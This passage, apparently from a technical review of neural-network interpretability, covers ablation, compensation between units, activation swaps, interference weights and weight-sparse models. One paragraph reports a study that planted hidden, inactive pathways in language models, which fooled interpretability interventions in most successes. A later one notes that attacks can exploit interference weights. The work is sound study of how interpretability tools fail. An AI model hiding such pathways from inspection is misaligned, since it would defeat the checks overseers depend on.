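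Gurnee and colleagues added the activations in their own analysis, so the result shows that the information is available in the group but not that the model uses this sum. To test whether it does, a researcher could ablate the three neurons separately and together. If later layers use the threshold of 2.5, removing any one neuron would lower the sum for "social security" to 2, and the model would fail to detect the phrase. If they use other neurons as well, removing all three may still have little effect.

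Unlike Huang and colleagues' work on explained neurons, more recent studies have found fairly small groups of neurons with strong effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They also changed the model's answer to a question by altering small sets of neurons that represent intermediate steps, such as which state a city is in. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) narrowed the circuit for another grammatical task to 18 neurons in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

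These methods rank neurons by their estimated effect on the output before testing them. In the second study, two versions of the ranking shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. A neuron with a minor role in a task may therefore be easy to miss, even if the most important ones are clear. The tasks are also common grammatical ones, so researchers would have to rank neurons on inputs that contain a rare feature to find a group that uses it.

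### Compensation by other units

Removing a unit can have a small effect even when the unit contributes a lot. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ablated whole layers of a language model and found that later layers partly made up for the loss. This compensation peaked at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 percent of the variance in how later layers' contributions changed. The ablations still affected the output, but much less than they would have without compensation.

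*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent self-repair comes from later units that were already offsetting the ablated unit before the ablation. Suppose a unit adds 5 to the score of a possible next token, and a later unit that takes it as input subtracts 3. Ablating the first unit removes both contributions, so the score falls by 2 instead of 5, which looks like self-repair even though no backup has switched on.

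Researchers can separate these effects by ablating the unit while holding later units at their original activations. In this example, the score then falls by the full 5. They can also ablate suspected backups together. If either of two units is enough to detect chess notation, the network misses it only when both are removed, so researchers who ablated just one would wrongly conclude that its response is noise.

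### Swaps that activate dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce the expected answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* by swapping values along a direction that spans several units. Part of such a direction may be causally disconnected, meaning that changing it doesn't affect the output. Another part may be dormant, meaning that it hardly varies on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it took an unusual value.

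A two-unit example shows how this works. The first unit varies between inputs but has no connection to the output, while the second is connected to the output but stays at zero. One input gives the activations (2, 0) and another gives (0, 0). If a researcher copies the first input's position along the direction (1, 1) into the second input's activations, the result is (1, 1). The second unit is now active, although it was zero on both inputs, so the output may change as expected.

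Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving something away, the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. They trained a direction in one layer's neurons so that swapping along it would make the model favour the other name. The swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, but by only 13.5 percent once they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Swapping all the neurons in the layer strengthened the preference by 8 percent. If the layer normally carried the information, the full swap should have weakened the preference too.

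Makelov and colleagues got more reliable results in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs that passes from one layer to the next. There, the trained direction, its connected part and the full swap had similar effects. They recommend running such searches at points like this, which all the information has to pass through, and checking the mechanism as well as the final answer.

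Swapping one whole unit's activation avoids this trick, but it can still create an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose two units' activations lie within distance 1 of (0, 0) on all natural inputs. Combining the first activation from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside that region. A later unit that computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1.5) would never fire on natural inputs, where a₁ + a₂ is at most about 1.41, but it fires after the swap. The change is harmless if later layers ignore it.

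Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to see how often such pathways mislead researchers. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. On a task that required "he" or "she", directions trained to produce the expected answer relied mainly on the planted pathways in 81 to 100 percent of their successes, except when the pathways kept every neuron within its usual range. In unmodified models, standard interventions depended on later neurons outside their natural ranges in at most 0.8 percent of successful cases.

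That low rate is reassuring only for pathways that take neurons outside their natural ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left those ranges, but at most 2.6 percent when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Changing a single unit can create such a combination, so a surprising result needs further checks, such as repeating the swap between closely matched inputs.

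### Several sets of neurons may work equally well

A genuine effect doesn't show that the network stores a feature only in that unit. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined an earlier claim that a few neurons control whether a language model invents facts. They trained a classifier to predict false answers from 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and kept the few neurons it relied on. On general-knowledge questions, silencing nine of them lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. The drop was small but statistically significant, and silencing random neurons from the same layers didn't reproduce it.

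Across three sets of questions, however, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron the classifier had not selected. Retraining on resampled data often produced a different selection. A classifier designed to spread its weight over correlated neurons agreed with the original on at most a quarter of the selected neurons. Other sets of neurons would probably work about as well, though Cavus and colleagues inferred this from the correlations and didn't ablate the alternatives.

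Correlations measured on ordinary text could identify the wrong neurons for a rare feature. Two neurons that both respond to "social security" may be almost perfectly correlated even if only one of them responds to chess notation, while two that share only the response to chess may have a correlation near zero. To find neurons that could replace a unit on its exceptions, a researcher should compare activations on texts with the rare feature and on similar texts without it, then ablate the candidates together.

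## Weights: telling learned connections from interference

Interventions can test an exception only after someone has found it. Reading the weights could in principle reveal exceptions that nobody has observed, because a network has a finite number of weights and uses the same ones on every input.

Consider a unit with activation ReLU(w · h + b). If h is a sum of feature directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength f_i, then

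w · h = Σ f_i (w · d_i).

The product w · d_i is the virtual weight from feature i to the unit. Calculating it requires no text or images, so a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens is as easy to check as a common one. With a complete list of features, a researcher could work out which of them can make the unit fire.

Superposition makes even a complete list hard to interpret. In the earlier two-unit example, a later unit that detects "social security" from the first unit alone has a virtual weight of 0.6 from the unrelated feature, whether or not that connection is useful. A negative weight from the second unit can cancel this virtual weight. But when a layer holds more features than dimensions, each later unit has fewer weights than virtual weights, so removing one unwanted connection usually changes others. Researchers call these unwanted connections interference weights.

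### A toy model with a known answer

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to the toy network that copies its input features through a narrow hidden layer. The network outputs ReLU(Ux + b), where U = WᵀW contains the virtual weights from every input feature to every output feature. Copying requires only a connection from each feature to itself, so the researchers knew which connections the network should have.

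They used 100 features, each present 2 percent of the time, and 20 hidden dimensions. U then has 10,000 entries, calculated from only 2,000 trained weights. Ideally, the 9,900 entries that connect different features would all be zero, but this is impossible. If every direction has length 1, the diagonal entries of U add up to 100, and a matrix that passes through 20 dimensions must then have squared entries that add up to at least

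100² / 20 = 500.

The diagonal contributes 100 of this, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900 entries. Their typical size is therefore at least √(400/9,900), or about 0.2. Even in the best arrangement, an unwanted connection is typically about a fifth as strong as an intended one.

The note gives two definitions of an interference weight. The first compares U with the ideal weights that training would produce if it could set every virtual weight directly, without the narrow layer:

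interference = U − U_ideal.

The second removes one virtual weight at a time and measures the change in loss:

ΔL(U_ij) = loss without U_ij − loss with U_ij.

One definition of interference is the difference between a weight's actual and ideal values. Another classifies a weight as real if removing it raises the loss, and as interference if removing it lowers the loss or makes no difference. These definitions can disagree about a connection with an ideal value of 1 and an actual value of 0.8. Under the first, the missing 0.2 is interference, while under the second, the whole connection is real.

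Olah and colleagues also trained a second network from a different random seed and compared the two sets of virtual weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. They had stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from language models. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more structured but still differed between the networks.

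Interference weights can be hard to tell from learned connections by size alone. In a language model, Olah and colleagues saw large overlaps in size between connections that seemed real and connections that seemed unwanted. They reproduced this overlap in a second toy model, which had to compute a random set of connections between 128 features through 16 dimensions. The overlap disappeared when they trained that model to convergence. They describe all of this work as very preliminary.

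### A connection from "IN" to "utions"

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the loss test to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters that they had trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. After fitting a transcoder to its neurons, they multiplied the matrices along each path between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for every original parameter. The transformer has no normalisation layers, so these products are the same on every input.

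They measured two properties of each connection. Effectiveness is how much the connection changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

Here a lists the connection's contribution to the score of every possible next token, and p lists the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens. Var_p(a) is the variance of the contributions, weighted by those probabilities, and E is the average over the training text. For a connection that leads directly to a single token j, this becomes

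effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

where w is the virtual weight and s is the strength of its source. A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is never a plausible next token.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the connection is removed, the same quantity as ΔL in the toy model. For a direct connection to token j, it is

helpfulness = E[ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j comes next)],

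where the last factor is 1 if the next token really is j and 0 otherwise. A positive value means that the connection helps, and a negative value means that it does harm.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in capitalised paper titles. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two measures separate such a connection from a useful one.

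| Connection from "IN" | Virtual weight | Predicted probability | How often it follows | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "E" | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| "utions" | 2 | 0.00004 | never | 0.00008 | −0.00003 |

The last two columns are averages over occurrences of "IN". The weight to "utions" is twice as large but a thousand times less effective, because other paths through the model keep the token's probability close to zero. In the real model, this connection is also about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "E" up to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

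This example is convincing because tokens and output scores are known exactly, without a dictionary, so nobody can attribute the strange connection to a badly estimated feature.

Across the model, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and pointed to pieces of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words, the largest weights pointed to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective and harmful. Someone reading only the weights might have concluded that the French feature also had a role in Arabic.

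Effectiveness was a better guide. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and within each type of connection the best were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and removing 85 percent raised it by about 0.07. The full model's loss was 3.38. Most virtual weights can evidently be removed without increasing the loss much, but the number left is still large. About 48 percent of a random sample of 7,765 weights had positive average helpfulness. The 2.4 percent of weights that account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness would still number about 8 million, almost three times the original parameter count.

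### Testing the connection behind a rare response

A unit's rare response can be a product of interference in the same way as the prediction of "utions". Suppose that a unit detects "social security" but also fires on chess notation. If v is the virtual weight from chess notation to the unit and f is that feature's strength, removing only this connection changes the activation from

ReLU(w · h + b) to ReLU(w · h + b − fv).

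If removing the connection raises the loss, the model benefits from the unit's response to chess, and if it lowers the loss, the response is harmful interference. On an exception that contains no part of the phrase, removing the connection often has the same effect as replacing the activation with the rule's prediction. The two differ when the phrase and the notation occur together, because removing the connection leaves the unit's response to the phrase in place.

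The connection has no effect when chess notation is absent, so its average effect over all text is its average effect on chess notation multiplied by how often the notation occurs. The two averages therefore have the same sign, and a researcher can find out whether the connection helps by testing it on chess texts, without running the model on billions of other tokens. The texts have to resemble the chess in the training data, and the measurement has to include the effect on later tokens.

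Ranking every connection by its average effect is less suitable for rare features, because effectiveness is also proportional to how often the source is active. Suppose that chess notation occurs once in a million tokens and has a direct connection to an output token as strong as that of "E" in the table. Its average effectiveness is 0.08 divided by a million, or 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 100 times the cutoff at which Turner and colleagues had removed 85 percent of the weights, so the connection would be kept. It would fall below the cutoff if chess notation occurred less than once in about 100 million tokens, or if the virtual weight were about a tenth as large. Although the weights cover every possible input, ranking them this way depends on a finite sample of inputs.

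The size of an incoming weight can also be misleading. One feature in the one-layer model fires on newlines in blocks of code. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. A list of the largest positive weights would therefore wrongly suggest a rule about position. The direct weight from the newline token is weak. Turner and colleagues found that attention to tokens typical of code excites the feature, and that strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from firing on them.

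Comparing two random seeds works poorly for a single unit in a language model, because the features that share a neuron may depend on the random start. In the toy study, feature 7 meant the same thing in both networks, so the researchers could compare its connections directly. But if one neuron in a language model responds to both "social security" and chess notation, a second model could detect them with separate neurons and use both responses. The lack of a chess response in the second model's "social security" neuron would then not show whether the chess response was interference in the first model.

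All of this assumes that the researcher knows the direction for chess notation. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how accurately dictionaries recover such directions. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time, so that the neurons could serve as known features. Directions from a transcoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest true directions, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. Errors of this size can create virtual weights that the true direction lacks or hide ones it has, and a feature missing from the dictionary has no virtual weights.

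The calculation also becomes impractical for large models. If two layers have ten million dictionary features each, there are 100 trillion possible connections between them, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features. A single unit has only one possible connection to each feature in a dictionary, so the test is more practical for checking one rule than for explaining a whole network.

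### Building a detector from its rule

Researchers can also test an explanation of the weights by building a network from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied InceptionV1's weights to work out how it detects curves, then used the main ideas to build an artificial network from scratch. When both networks were shown drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial curve detectors responded approximately as the originals did.

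This is strong evidence that the proposed algorithm can detect curves, and good evidence that InceptionV1 uses something similar. It provides little evidence about rare responses, because every test image was a drawn curve. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the series, claimed that the units have no meaningful secondary function and promised further evidence from their mechanics, but this comparison can't provide that evidence.

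The artificial detectors could still help find exceptions. Their designers gave them no second feature, so any natural image that strongly activates an original detector but not its copy would be worth examining. Many of these images would probably reveal faults in the copy, which is less robust to colour and texture.

Later weights in the natural network can also remove an unwanted response. *Curve Detectors* reports that units in layer 3a respond to the curves they prefer and, weakly, to curves facing the opposite way. The curve detectors in the next layer, 3b, don't have this second response, so some of the weights leading into 3b must cancel it. A researcher who looked only for weights that excite a curve detector would miss the purpose of these canceling weights.

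### Training networks with fewer connections

A unit's weights would be easier to check if there were fewer of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of connections that could still perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

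One circuit determines whether a string is closed with a single or double quotation mark. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Any second function of these components must use the other 32 or reuse the 9. Inspecting 32 connections is feasible, though each could still carry several features.

Gao and colleagues used the weights of another circuit to predict exceptions before anyone had seen them. The circuit closes nested lists in Python, and one of its channels appears to measure how deeply the lists are nested. The weights showed that this channel actually averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They therefore expected that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and that a very long list would dilute the signal until the model treated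 a nested list as flat. The full model made both mistakes.

This is the best example here of using weights to find inputs that break a local rule. The channel averages opening brackets rather than measuring nesting depth. That description also covers the exceptions, so the channel isn't responding to an unrelated feature on those inputs.

Gao and colleagues also examined components across the whole training distribution, beyond the 20 tasks, and found that some had a single meaning there and others didn't. They selected their clearest example for display, and they report that concepts in more complex circuits are still spread over components that have other functions. They didn't measure how often a component responds to a rare, unrelated feature. Pruning a model for one task can hide such a response, because it keeps only what the task needs. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication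 by Drori, which found that these small circuits can misrepresent what the model computes. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so large ones are not yet practical.

### Merging and splitting neurons

Korznikov and colleagues trained 1,024 ordinary neurons to reproduce the output of one layer of 8,192 sparse ones, which makes it possible to watch polysemantic neurons form. For each ordinary neuron, they measured which sparse neurons tended to be active at the same time. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of the total. The four most influential for neuron 310 fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and each promotes a different kind of next word.

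The merged neurons' weights partly reflected this mixture. The researchers averaged the sparse neurons' weights according to how active each one was, and the result had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the ordinary neuron's weights, against 0.15 in a shuffled comparison. This supports the idea that compression makes features share neurons, but a rare feature hardly affects such an average. During training, the researchers also reset any sparse neuron that fired on fewer than one token in 200,000. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would be unlikely to keep its own neuron, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to it.

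In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) divided each neuron's inputs among several smaller neurons while keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. In one test, a network had to recognise whether all the variables were true in at least one of eight groups of four. With eight neurons, its accuracy was 78.7 percent. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4 percent when the split kept each group of variables together, and to 88.7 percent when the split was random.

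The improvement fits the view that features interfere harmfully when they share neurons. But on image datasets, random splits did about as well as splits based on estimated features, so better accuracy doesn't show that the new neurons match real features. Kong and colleagues measured accuracy, the overlap between features and the similarity between neurons' weights. An isolated response to one rare feature would barely change any of these.

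Other methods split a unit according to what activates it. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes two for image networks. PURE, by Dreyer and colleagues (2024), separates a neuron into virtual units by finding a different upstream circuit for each concept. Hesse and colleagues (2025) divide a channel into several real ones using the distinct patterns of earlier activations that feed it. If chess notation and "social security" reach a unit through different earlier units, a similar method might separate them. But the researcher first needs inputs that contain chess notation, since without them there is no second pattern to find.

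### Can researchers ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues think that alignment researchers, who study whether a model's aims match what people intend, can probably concentrate on the real weights. Interference weights are by-products of compression, and the loss would be no higher without them, so training doesn't favour their effects. But the researchers are not fully convinced, writing that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that interference may still matter, only less than real weights do. They think the answer could determine whether anyone can understand a whole network from its weights, instead of explaining one input at a time.

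The argument against ignoring interference is that the network still computes with it. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help to cause adversarial examples, and an attack can exploit a connection whether or not training favoured it. Turner and colleagues hold that ineffective or harmful weights are not valid lessons the model has learned, but they also describe large virtual weights as a real part of its computation.

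If a local rule describes what a model has learned to use a unit for, such as detecting "social security", a harmful response to chess notation doesn't contradict it. But the response is an exception, whatever its origin, if the rule is that the unit fires only on "social security".

Even the narrower claim about learning requires a reliable way to identify interference, but the loss test depends on the training data. The connection from "IN" to "utions" does little because other paths outweigh it on ordinary text, but an unusual input might weaken those paths. Turner and colleagues also found no natural cutoff between effective and ineffective weights, because effectiveness varied continuously over ten orders of magnitude. A learned connection from a very rare feature can have as little average effect as an accidental one, so discarding every weight below a threshold may remove the rarest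 things the model has learned along with the interference.
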